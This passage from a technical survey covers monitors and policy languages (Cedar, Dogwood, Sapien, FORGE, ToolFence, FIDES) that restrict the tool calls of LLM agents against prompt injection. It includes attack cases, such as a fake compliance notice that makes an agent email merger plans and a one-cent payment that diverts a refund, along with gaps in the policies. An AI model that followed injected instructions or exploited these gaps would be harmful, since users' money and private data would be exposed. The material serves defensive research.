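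It also matters who supplies the facts a rule checks. A login token comes from an identity provider, but the agent's model writes the arguments of a tool call. One of AWS's sample conditions allows an action only when its approval status is "approved-by-manager". If that status reaches the rule as an argument, a hijacked agent can fill in the right value. A monitor that looks up the approval in the company's records prevents this without changing the rule's logic. Likewise, the labels in the medical policy are useful only if the monitor sets them and the agent cannot.

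AWS has since added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls directly.

### Drafting rules from plain language

AgentCore includes a service that drafts Cedar rules from English. The service became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call until a rule permits it. The service writes candidate rules and checks them against the gateway's description of the tools. AWS says it also uses automated reasoning to test safety conditions. Each candidate comes with the results, so the policy author can choose between them. The service can now also draft Dogwood rules.

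AWS advises authors to make their rules precise before its service translates them into policy. "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" is too vague and should give a limit, such as $10,000. "Allow access to the refund tool" doesn't specify who gets access, and "A or B and C" needs brackets. By these standards, "Refund the person who sent me money last week" is a poor instruction because it contains no name or amount. The service is meant for people who write lasting rules for a whole organisation and can rephrase them. Translating those rules is easier than writing a policy from one user's request.

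Vatsa and colleagues point out that AWS's service and the system built by Mondl and colleagues mostly check general properties, such as whether a rule is valid, whether it can ever apply and whether it conflicts with another. A rule can pass all of these checks and still permit the wrong requests.

### Rules that compile

A Cedar policy is valid if it follows the language's grammar and agrees with the schema. Current models nearly always write valid policies when they are given the schema. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 written requirements from 44 domains and allowed one attempt at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.87% of them and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for all of them. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, did so for 45.07%, even with extra guidance on the syntax, and for 99.20% after training on about 4,400 examples.

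The task is harder when the model must also write the schema. Vatsa and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 produced a valid schema and policy for 155 of 221 benchmark tasks on the first attempt and for 199 within three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 produced none. For three collections of requirements from existing systems, neither model produced a valid result.

Results for Rego are similar when a model attempts a rule. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a pipeline that splits a written statement into its decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, then generates Rego. The pipeline accepted 389 of 485 statements as access rules, and 371 of the resulting policies compiled. The paper doesn't name the language model it used.

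A policy that compiles may still be wrong. One of the requirements that Zhou and colleagues used concerns payments by finance managers. They may pay invoices only during business hours, and each invoice needs approval, except when the manager is working on the corporate network. A model might write the exception as a separate rule:

```
permit (principal in Role::"finance_manager",
  action == Action::"issue_payment", resource)
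when { context.business_hours && resource.approved };

permit (principal in Role::"finance_manager",
  action == Action::"issue_payment", resource)
when { context.corporate_network };
```

Both rules are valid Cedar and look sensible separately, but together they let a manager on the corporate network issue payments at midnight. The exception should waive only the approval requirement, so the condition should be `context.business_hours && (resource.approved || context.corporate_network)`.

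### Rules that mean what was asked

To find such errors, Zhou and colleagues compared each policy with a verification plan, a set of checks that the solver can decide exactly. Some checks are floors, which describe requests the policy must permit, and others are ceilings, which limit what it may permit. A policy that fails a floor is too strict, and one that fails a ceiling is too loose. A third type requires the policy to permit at least one request of a given kind.

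GPT-6 Astra's policies passed every check in the plan for 33.60% of the requirements, and Claude Opus 5's did so for 30.67%, although both models' policies passed more than 70% of a plan's checks on average. Most policies were therefore partly right, but in access control a single wrong rule may let an attacker in.

Some of these failures may be due to the plans, which came from AutoCedar, Vatsa and colleagues' system. A plan fixes one reading of a requirement that may have several. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models may have learned that reading, an opportunity the frontier models did not have. Their best version of Qwen3.5-9B met 46.93% of the plans, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B met 48.00%.

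The fine-tuned 9B model's success rate rose from 42.93% to 64.00% when it tried again after seeing which checks its policy had failed, with example requests. The rate rose by two points when the model was told only that the policy had failed. Training on a fixed vocabulary helped even more. After training on 1,024 cases from one invented organisation with a single schema and six actions, the model solved 243 of 256 new cases from that organisation.

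AutoCedar builds such feedback into policy writing and settles the plan before it writes the policy. It splits the written requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another language model, approves each one. Software then combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. The model writes a policy, the solver checks it, and after each failure the model receives an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. On 100 benchmark tasks, GPT-5.5 met the plan for 85 with a single attempt, for 94 when it received the checker's raw output, and for all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions.

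These results show that a model can satisfy a correct plan, but a plan can be wrong. In an example by Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants members of her band to be able to download her album. If the schema gives each user a role and the rule tests for the role "band member", members of any band can download it. No later check against the plan can catch this, because the plan contains the same mistake.

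The researchers measured such errors on 200 requirements that had independent reference policies. They started from structured specifications, which a program compiled into Cedar and a language model rewrote as prose. GPT-6-Luna then received the prose and the reference schema. Its policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases with AutoCedar and in 132 when it wrote the policy directly. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish. In the other 19 cases, the policy satisfied its own plan, but the plan was wrong. In 17 of these, the plan required the policy to permit requests that the reference denied.

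A second test used 316 access requests derived from the written requirements of a course-registration system, a conference-management system and a health-records system. Each method also had to write its own schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of these correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

Almost all of the difference came from the health records, where the directly written policy got only 51 of 189 decisions right, compared with 58 of 64 on the other two systems. Vatsa and colleagues explain that its health-records schema used generic resources and broad actions, which lost the distinctions the rules depended on. One poor schema can cause many wrong decisions, so the 138 errors on health records are not independent.

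Direct generation succeeded in 85 of 100 tasks on one benchmark and 66% of cases on another, while the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested succeeded about a third of the time. These results come from different models as well as different benchmarks, but they vary too widely for any single figure to represent how well models write Cedar. Vatsa and colleagues say that the requirements language models wrote from structured specifications are more explicit than real documents. The version of AutoCedar in which a person approves the conditions is still untested.

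Evidence on whether generated Rego expresses the intended policy is weaker. In *Structured Decomposition*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran a more elaborate version of their pipeline on 372 statements and compared it with a single prompt to the same model, an unspecified version of Claude. They counted a policy as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, and passed tests in which it had to allow one kind of request and deny another. The pipeline produced correct policies for 50.3% of the statements and the single prompt for 15.3%. Most of the gap arose because the single prompt produced Rego for only 77 statements. On those 77, the pipeline was correct for 90.9% and the single prompt for 74.0%.

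In *Prose2Policy*, the pipeline generated tests from the same analysis of the statement that it used for the policy, so a misreading could affect both. Of the compiled policies, 98.9% passed the tests that required a denial, but a policy that denies everything would pass them too. Only 82.2% passed the tests that required permission. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of these failures to faulty tests, which is plausible but hard to confirm without an independent reference.

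Their list of errors that still compile is more useful than the percentages. Models drop qualifiers such as "for their team". They turn "the assigned nurse" into a rule for every nurse, which is the same mistake as the one about the band. They also translate a prohibition into only the line that makes `allow` false by default. That policy denies the action on its own, but the action is allowed once another rule permits it. Of the 77 statements that both methods attempted, eight were prohibitions. The single prompt wrote a working `deny` rule for three of them and the pipeline for seven.

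Of these researchers, only Mondl and colleagues tested generated rules on an agent's tool calls. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar policy from a source text of 88 rules for the patient-records agent, 23 of which an earlier team had programmed by hand. Cedar's tools then checked the policy for errors and contradictions, a smaller Gemini model judged whether it matched the source text, and Gemini 3 Pro revised it. The researchers also added Cedar rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from the earlier team's code.

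Mondl and colleagues then applied the policy to recordings of earlier agent runs. On ordinary tasks with no attack, it blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They take the high rate as a sign that their rules cover more of the written policy than the handwritten ones did. A policy that makes the agent useless for changing records would also produce a high rate, and they didn't measure utility. The rules that most often blocked calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain the user's confirmation. The written policy does include these requirements, so the translation may be faithful to a policy that the recorded agents had never been told to follow.

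None of these studies gave the same requirements to the same model in both languages. The Cedar studies used a solver to compare policies over every possible request, while the Rego studies relied on a few generated tests, so the higher Rego percentages do not show that models write Rego better. Cedar's validator and solver make errors in generated policies easier to find, and the gains from detailed feedback suggest that this also makes the policies easier to correct.

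## Policies that depend on earlier tool calls

The Cedar and Rego policies for the refund request needed a list of last week's payments, and somebody had to program the monitor to build it. Other requests need other facts, such as which emails the agent has read, and nobody can write that code in advance for every request. Under a stateful policy, the verdict on a call depends on earlier calls and their results. The policy generator specifies which of these the monitor must store, so nobody has to write new code for each request.

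Tiffany and colleagues argue that the refund request needs this kind of policy, because the agent learns the recipient and the amount only by reading the transactions.

### Looking back within a session

Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, lets individual rules depend on earlier events. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the previous hour. Rules can also count earlier events, add up their amounts, or require that a condition has held since a particular event. The policy engine records the history, so nobody has to write code to track it.

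The history covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. With a limit of five refunds per session, the count therefore restarts at zero in a new session. Adding or changing a history-dependent rule also ends every open session that has such rules on the same policy engine. Organisations can accept this for rules they keep for months, but it makes Dogwood awkward to use when each user request needs a new policy.

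### Sapien's sequences of calls

Sapien, the system by Tiffany and colleagues, writes a new stateful policy for each request. The policy is a regular expression that describes sequences of tool calls, whereas Conseca uses regular expressions for text patterns. In Sapien's notation, `a . b` means `a` and then `b`, `a + b` means either one, `a*` means `a` any number of times, and `a || b` means both, with their steps interleaved in any order. A call may run only if adding it to the calls so far produces the beginning of a permitted sequence.

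A policy for the refund request could look like this, with illustrative tool and field names:

```
list_transactions@history
  . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me),
               amount=PREDICATE(was_paid))

def last_week():
    return [t for t in history.result
            if t["incoming"] and in_last_week(t["date"])]

def paid_me(recipient):
    return any(t["sender"] == recipient for t in last_week())

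def was_paid(amount):
    return any(t["amount"] == amount for t in last_week())
```

The `@history` part stores the call and its result in a variable. The predicates are ordinary Python functions that compare a proposed argument with the stored result. The agent cannot pay anyone before it has read the transactions, and it can make only one payment, because the sequence ends after that payment. In Cedar, the monitor had to remove each refunded payment from the list to get the same effect.

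The policy has a gap that the Cedar version did not have. A Sapien predicate receives the value of one argument, so these two functions check the recipient and the amount separately. An attacker could send the user one cent and then, through a hijacked agent, receive the $500 that somebody else had paid. The generator could close the gap by requiring that the list contain exactly one incoming payment. This also fits the request, which refers to a single person, but anyone could then block the refund by sending the user a cent.

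Sapien enforces the policy by compiling the expression into an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that stand for permitted calls. The refund automaton has three states: nothing read, transactions read, and refund sent. The monitor tracks the current state and the stored results.

Sometimes a call fits more than one place in the policy. Tiffany and colleagues describe a user who wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with an email search, so when the agent searches for "Bob", the monitor cannot determine which subtask the search belongs to and tracks both possibilities. After a second search, for "Acme", it has two versions of the history, with the search results swapped between the subtasks. When the agent then forwards a message, the predicate for that call requires the message to be an Acme invoice from the search assigned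 to the forwarding subtask. Only one version passes, and the monitor discards the other.

The generator writes the policy in two model calls. The first drafts it from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the second checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and corrects it. The agent sees the finished policy. When the monitor refuses a call, it returns the code of the predicate that failed.

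Some conditions cannot be checked by Python code alone. If the user says "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", a predicate can call a language model to check whether the email is a faithful summary of the file. The model receives only the two texts and outputs yes or no. An injection in the file may cause a wrong "yes", but that cannot change the recipient or permit a second email, because the rest of the policy still applies.

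### Filling in the policy later

For the to-do request, whose tasks are unknown until the agent opens the list, Sapien's `defer` operator leaves a hole in the policy:

```
read_file(path="todo.txt")@todo . defer(gen_todo)

def gen_todo():
    return f"Do these tasks: {todo.result}"
```

At first the agent can only read the file. When it reaches the hole, Sapien passes the text of the list to the policy generator as if it were a user request, and inserts the resulting sub-policy. Suppose the list contains two tasks, forwarding Acme's invoice to the accounts department and emailing Alice a summary of notes.md. The sub-policy could be:

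```
(search_emails@found
   . forward_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_acme_invoice),
                   to="accounts@corp.example"))
|| (read_file(path="notes.md")@notes
   . send_email(to="alice@corp.example",
                body=PREDICATE(is_summary)))
```

The agent can now send at most two messages, each to a fixed recipient.

Here the generator reads outside data, which Sapien otherwise forbids. Tiffany and colleagues defend the exception by arguing that a user who says "do the tasks on my list" has made the list part of the request, as though its text were in the prompt. Someone who can edit the list doesn't need a prompt injection, since they can add a task. The argument is sound for a list that only the user can edit, but weaker for a shared one.

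Progent also lets a model revise the policy as results arrive, and relies on its solver and an approver to catch revisions that expand permissions. In Sapien, the policy determines where new text may shape the rules, so an email the agent happens to read while forwarding the invoice cannot add a permission. However, the user never approves the new sub-policy.

### Testing against a fully hijacked agent

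Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models, each serving as both the agent and the policy generator. For comparison, the same models also generated an allowlist of tool names for each task. All four models ran every AgentDojo task. On Toolathlon, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the full set, and the four-model comparison used 20 randomly chosen tasks.

The security test, described with the benchmarks, checks whether the policy would let a hijacked agent achieve the attacker's goal through any sequence of calls. Only the first policy and sub-policies built from text the attacker cannot alter count as sound. The test treats any other sub-policy as permitting every tool, and every yes-or-no question to a model as answered in the attacker's favour.

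The researchers check in steps whether an attack can succeed. If the policy forbids a tool that the attacker needs, the attack fails. If it permits the attack sequence that AgentDojo provides, the attack succeeds. In the remaining cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash receives the policy and the goal and searches for a permitted sequence that works. The researchers judge any cases that are still unresolved by hand. A failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, so the blocking rates may be somewhat too high.

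The table gives the share of attacks that each policy blocked.

| Model | AgentDojo, allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon (20 tasks), allowlist | Toolathlon (20 tasks), Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

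The AgentDojo columns cover 949 attacks per model, but the Toolathlon columns cover only 40, so each attack changes a Toolathlon figure by 2.5 percentage points. Across all 212 Toolathlon attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash's allowlists blocked 32.4% and its Sapien policies blocked 64.6%.

The allowlists did well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks require a tool that the user's task does not. The Toolathlon attacks use the task's own tools, for example to route a student's campus walk through construction zones, so an allowlist of tool names can't block these calls without also blocking legitimate ones.

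Sapien's lead over the allowlist may come from both remembering earlier results and checking arguments at all. An allowlist with argument conditions, like Progent's, could also have restricted calls to a file path or recipient that the user had named. The comparison did not include such a policy, so it is unclear how much memory and argument checks each contributed.

### The attacks that remain

Most of the attacks that Sapien did not block, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depend on the meaning of text. Usually the attacker's goal concerns what the agent writes in a file, a message or its final answer. The policy either leaves that text unrestricted or asks a model about it, and the test assumes that the model is fooled. This group also includes attacks involving sub-policies built from text the attacker controls. One AgentDojo goal, which only requires the agent to output a certain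 sentence, accounts for 36% of all successful attacks on that benchmark. A monitor of tool calls couldn't stop it, because the final answer isn't a tool call.

A better policy in the same language would have stopped some of the remaining attacks, 1.8% of them on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. Toolathlon policies often restricted a file write to a folder without naming the file. One AgentDojo policy fixed which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. Another misspelt a parameter's name, so the real parameter had no restriction. Checking the policy against the tool descriptions, as Cedar's validator checks policies against a schema, would have caught the misspelling.

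The other 16.1% on AgentDojo came from unrestricted reading. Sapien often leaves read-only tools open so the agent can explore, and one attacker goal only requires the agent to visit a particular web address.

Generated policies were also sometimes too strict. One predicate checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's prompt, but the database had "London Luxury". A model asked to check a change to a rent "standing order" refused because the bank data recorded it as a one-time payment. Other policies left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

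On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, and agents with the allowlist completed up to two fewer. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, agents with Sapien completed 43 of 80 runs and unrestricted agents completed 45. The allowlist did no better than Sapien on Toolathlon with any model, although it doesn't limit how an agent uses a permitted tool.

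Tiffany and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an allowlist must either permit a tool entirely or block it. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to carry out a to-do list it receives by email. The allowlist generator withheld send_email because it could be used to steal data, and the task failed when the list called for a reply. Sapien deferred the decision, then allowed the agent to email only the sender. Its staged policies also seem to guide the agent. On Toolathlon tasks that agents completed both with Sapien and without a policy, they took 19.9% fewer turns with Sapien.

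Agents recovered from refusals more easily on Toolathlon's longer tasks, where they resolved 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents followed only 17 of 54 refusals with an allowed call, mostly because the task required the blocked payment or email and there was no alternative.

More precise policies take longer to generate. Generating one for a Toolathlon task took 148 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the allowlist, and the whole task took 679 seconds instead of 577. On the short AgentDojo tasks, policy generation took about two thirds of the total time. Filling in a deferred hole took another 74 to 196 seconds, depending on the model.

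### FORGE and the graph of causes

A Sapien policy records calls as a sequence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, whose monitor instead builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, linking each event to any earlier event that could have influenced it. A message from the agent's model is linked to everything in the conversation that the model received, because software cannot determine which parts the model used.

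FORGE uses policies written in Datalog, a rule language from database research. The rules below, simplified from the paper, block an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced it. `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and".

```
Tainted(e) :- Untrusted(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Secret(e)  :- Sensitive(e).
Secret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
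Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), Secret(a).
```

The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, which lets them follow influence through any number of steps.

Palumbo and colleagues compared this policy with an older one from military security, which gives the agent, each file and each recipient a clearance level. The agent may not read files above its level or write to recipients below it. The older policy needs no memory, because it depends on the agent's fixed level, not on what the agent has read. So an agent cleared for top-secret files could not email even a public document to someone with a lower clearance.

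The test agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, had to summarise a document and email the summary. In the attack, the document contained a fake compliance notice telling the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. It never sent them under either policy, and it completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials of one attack on a small model show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would fail.

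The rule against combining untrusted and sensitive data can block the medical request and still allow a leak. Filling in the clinic's form combines a web page with the patient's file, so the rule blocks the step the user asked for if form submission counts as an external send. If the agent reads the file first and then searches for the diagnosis, no untrusted text has influenced the search, so the rule allows it even though it leaks the diagnosis.

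FORGE's larger test ran GPT-4o five times through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks in AgentDojo. One policy follows the flow rules of Costa and colleagues, and refuses consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text. The other, which Palumbo and colleagues call a provenance policy, checks separately for each call whether the user asked for this kind of effect and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source. The configurations below also use a simple defence built into AgentDojo, which repeats the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

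| Configuration | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With tool_filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| With FORGE, flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy as under the flow policy, with a similar level of protection. It completed even more under tool_filter, AgentDojo's simple allowlist of tool names, but tool_filter stopped fewer attacks.

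Palumbo and colleagues require a policy fixed before the agent starts because, they argue, nobody can guarantee that a model's policy for a particular request is right. A language model can help translate written rules into Datalog, but someone must then check that every written requirement has a Datalog rule and that every Datalog rule has a basis in the text. The researchers translated the airline and retail rules from τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. With these policies in force, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

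The graph can also express conditions on earlier work. One policy for a coding agent blocks it from publishing code until a security scan has passed for every recent edit. A scan run before the edit doesn't satisfy the rule, because the scan must depend on the edit. A Sapien policy's generator could require a scan between editing and publishing, but it would have to specify the order of work in advance.

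### ToolFence's task contracts

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also uses a policy written for each request, but in a more limited form than Sapien's Python code. A model that sees only the request and trusted tool descriptions compiles a contract for each tool the task needs. The contract states what the tool may do, how often the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. It can fix an argument to an exact value from the user's request, or require it to come from a particular field in the result of a particular earlier call. It does not restrict arguments that carry no authority.

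For the refund request, the contract could read as follows:

```
send_money, at most once
  recipient: from list_transactions, field "sender"
  amount:    from list_transactions, field "amount"
```

The monitor checks that the proposed values appeared in those fields during the current session, and refuses the payment if the agent has not called list_transactions. It cannot apply a Python test to the dates, so a contract for list_transactions has to limit the period. The payment contract has the same gap as the Sapien policy, because it checks the recipient and the amount separately.

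If the agent proposes a call that no contract covers, a separate model reviews the call and may issue a new contract. For the to-do request, the agent would need this review before doing any kind of task that the original contracts did not cover.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four agent models on fixed sets of attacks. With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero and utility without attacks from 66.3% to 64.3%. These are ordinary attack success rates, so they are not comparable with Sapien's worst-case figures.

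The rules about sources made attacks less successful in an experiment on ASB with Llama-3.3-70B. Attacks succeeded in 5.1% of cases with the full system and in 24.0% when the monitor did not check the arguments. Removing the reviewer hardly affected security, but it reduced utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence.

ToolFence was weakest on AgentLAB, whose attacks spread instructions over several records that the agent reads during a long task. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. An attacker can add a false option to the data, and a contract that accepts any value from the right field will accept that one too. The reviewer may also approve an overly broad permission if the records make the malicious step look necessary.

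### What a permitted message can carry

A rule that ties a recipient to an earlier result restricts who receives a message but not its contents. Sapien does not restrict arguments that the policy leaves out. If send_money has an optional reference line, a hijacked agent can make the permitted refund and fill that line with details of the user's other transactions. The recipient did pay last week, but could be the attacker who made the one-cent payment.

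Palumbo and colleagues describe the same problem without an attacker. A manager's assistant asks a colleague's personal agent when the colleague is free, and the policy permits both the question and the reply. The agent's first draft mentions his doctor's appointments and his stress over a failed pitch. The structural rules allow this draft, but another rule blocks it because a language model finds that it gives reasons for his absence. The second draft lists only the times. The researchers acknowledge that a model may overlook a cleverly worded reason.

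Remembering the order of calls can sometimes prevent a leak without any judgement about content. For the medical request, Sapien's generator could write:

```
(web_search + fetch_page)*
  . read_file(path="medical_file.pdf")
  . submit_form(url=PREDICATE(on_clinic_site))
```

The agent can search freely until it opens the file. After that, it can only submit the form to the clinic. This keeps the diagnosis from reaching a search engine, unless the agent already knew it from the user or an earlier conversation.

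This works only if the agent can finish searching before it reads the file. If the clinic has a separate form for diabetic patients, the agent must open the file to know which form to look for, so the policy has to permit searches after the file is read. A predicate can compare each query with the stored text of the file, but it would miss paraphrases, just as a list of forbidden terms would.

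## Labels and taint tracking: rules about where data may go

Information-flow control gives every piece of data a label that records who may read it and whether its source is trusted. The monitor copies the labels of the inputs to everything derived from them, a process security researchers call taint tracking. A search query that the agent writes after reading the medical file therefore carries the file's label, even if the two have no word in common. The monitor does not examine the wording, whereas a predicate that compares each query with the file has to recognise the diagnosis in whatever words the agent uses for it.

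### How labels combine

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, arranges labels in a lattice, following a model of secure information flow that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. A lattice here is a set of labels ordered from less to more restrictive (⊑), in which any two labels have a join (⊔), the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels.

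A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from the same research group, describes an agent that answers Alex's emails. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco has also emailed Alex, but he is not yet allowed to see the figures. If the agent reads both emails and then writes a reply, the reply's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco in, the reply's readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it to him.

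An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. Untrusted is more restrictive, so data derived from even one untrusted source is untrusted. A full label pairs a reader set with an integrity value. The user's request normally starts with the least restrictive label, trusted and readable by anyone.

Labels must also pass through the language model. Like FORGE, FIDES treats everything the model received as a possible influence on its answer, so the answer gets the join of all the input labels. A tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Without further measures, the conversation's label can only become more restrictive as the agent works.

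### The two rules

The first section described one rule for influence coming in and another for data going out. With labels, both become short formulas:

```
influence rule:  label(decision) ⊔ label(arg 1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(arg n) = trusted

outgoing rule:   readers(channel) ⊆ readers(argument)
```

The influence rule applies to consequential calls, such as payments and deletions. The decision to make a call takes the label of the conversation in which the model proposed it. The outgoing rule applies to every argument that carries data to somebody else. The channel's readers are the recipients for an email and the members for a group chat. A web search must count as readable by anyone, since outsiders may be able to observe it.

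### The medical request, call by call

Before the monitor can apply these rules to the medical request, something has to translate "nobody but the clinic may see what is in the file" into a label that lists the file's permitted readers as {patient, clinic}. The table shows what happens with an agent that puts everything it reads into its conversation.

| Proposed call | Conversation's label before the call | Outgoing rule |
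|---|---|---|
| web_search("Northside Diabetes Clinic intake form") | anyone, trusted | allows |
| read_file("medical_file.pdf") | anyone, untrusted | allows, since nothing leaves |
| web_search("Northside Diabetes Clinic intake form") | patient and clinic, untrusted | denies |
| submit_form to northside.example | patient and clinic, untrusted | allows |

The two searches have identical text. The monitor denies the later one because the model wrote it after reading the file, and a search engine is not among the file's permitted readers. The repeated query would do no harm here. But the monitor would deny "type 2 diabetes intake form", a translation of it, or the code E11 for the same reason, without anyone having to list those terms in advance.

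The outgoing rule allows the form because the clinic is a permitted reader. This decision depends on the monitor correctly matching northside.example to the clinic. If the monitor accepted an address from the search results, an attacker could put up a convincing clinic website and receive the completed form. The address therefore has to come from a source the policy trusts, such as the user's contacts or the request itself.

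The influence rule would still block the submission, because sending a medical form is consequential and the conversation became untrusted when the search results entered it. So an agent that reads web pages directly cannot complete this request when both rules apply, no matter how carefully someone labels the file.

### FIDES: results the agent's model never sees

FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted data out of the conversation. The idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides the work between a model that has tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

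When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. Fields whose labels are no more restrictive than the conversation's are added to it. FIDES stores the others in variables and shows the agent's model only the variable names. The model can pass a variable's name as an argument, and FIDES inserts the stored value before the call runs. The value keeps its own label, so a call can combine a trusted decision and recipient with an untrusted message.

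To work with hidden text, the agent sends a question and some variables to an isolated model. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the conversation's label and the labels of the variables. For the medical request, in simplified notation with illustrative names, the agent could proceed as follows:

```
#results = web_search("Northside Diabetes Clinic intake form")
#link    = isolated_model("Find the link to the intake form", #results)
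#form    = fetch_page(#link)
#file    = read_file("medical_file.pdf")
#answers = isolated_model("Fill in the form from the file", #form, #file)
submit_form(site="northside.example", answers=#answers)
```

Neither the web pages nor the file has entered the model's context, so its conversation is still labeled as trusted and readable by anyone, and the agent could run another search after the read_file call. The variable #answers has the readers {patient, clinic}, and the agent sends it only to the clinic. At worst, an injection on the form's page can corrupt the answers or put more of the file into them than the clinic needs.

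The answers are untrusted because the form came from the web, so the influence rule as written above still denies the submission. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested would allow it, because that version checks only the label of the decision, not the labels of the arguments. It also creates variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so it would put a trusted medical file straight into the conversation.

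Some requests require the agent to learn something about the hidden data. If the user asks for a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting, the agent has to know whether one does. FIDES has a tool that reveals a variable to the agent's model, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label. To reduce the danger, the isolated model can be confined to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The type of the answer becomes part of its label, ordered by how much information it can hold:

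```
yes/no  ⊑  choice from a list  ⊑  free text
```

A policy may then let the agent create the event based on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit an instruction into it.

This reasoning is sound for integrity but weaker for confidentiality. Suppose the clinic has a separate form for diabetic patients, and the agent asks the isolated model whether the patient is diabetic. The one-bit answer reveals the diagnosis, so a policy that releases short answers because they carry little information would disclose the fact the user wanted to protect.

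### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They ran the security test on GPT-4o, with planted instructions written as if the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

The undefended agent carried out 152 injections. With tool_filter, AgentDojo's allowlist of tool names, the agent carried out 20, and FIDES with its flow rules off allowed 21. With the flow rules on, no attack succeeded, whether or not the agent used variables. Hiding data in variables was not enough by itself, because the model could still request their contents and then follow the instructions it found.

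The researchers reached these counts by inspecting the successes that AgentDojo's scripts had reported. The scripts recorded 20 successes for the plain agent with flow rules and 3 for FIDES. Some were calls that the monitor blocked but the script counted anyway. Others were actions that the rules permit, such as creating a calendar event with no participants, or changes to the agent's written answer, such as praise for the attacker's hotel. The zero means that no attack broke the rules, though some still achieved what the attacker wanted.

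The labels also favoured the defence. The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that some AgentDojo attack uses. This gives a clear baseline, but it meant that no injection could arrive through a field the monitor trusted. In practice, somebody has to decide which fields an attacker might reach before seeing the attacks.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

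| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, flow rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with flow rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no rules | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, flow rules | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES with flow rules | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

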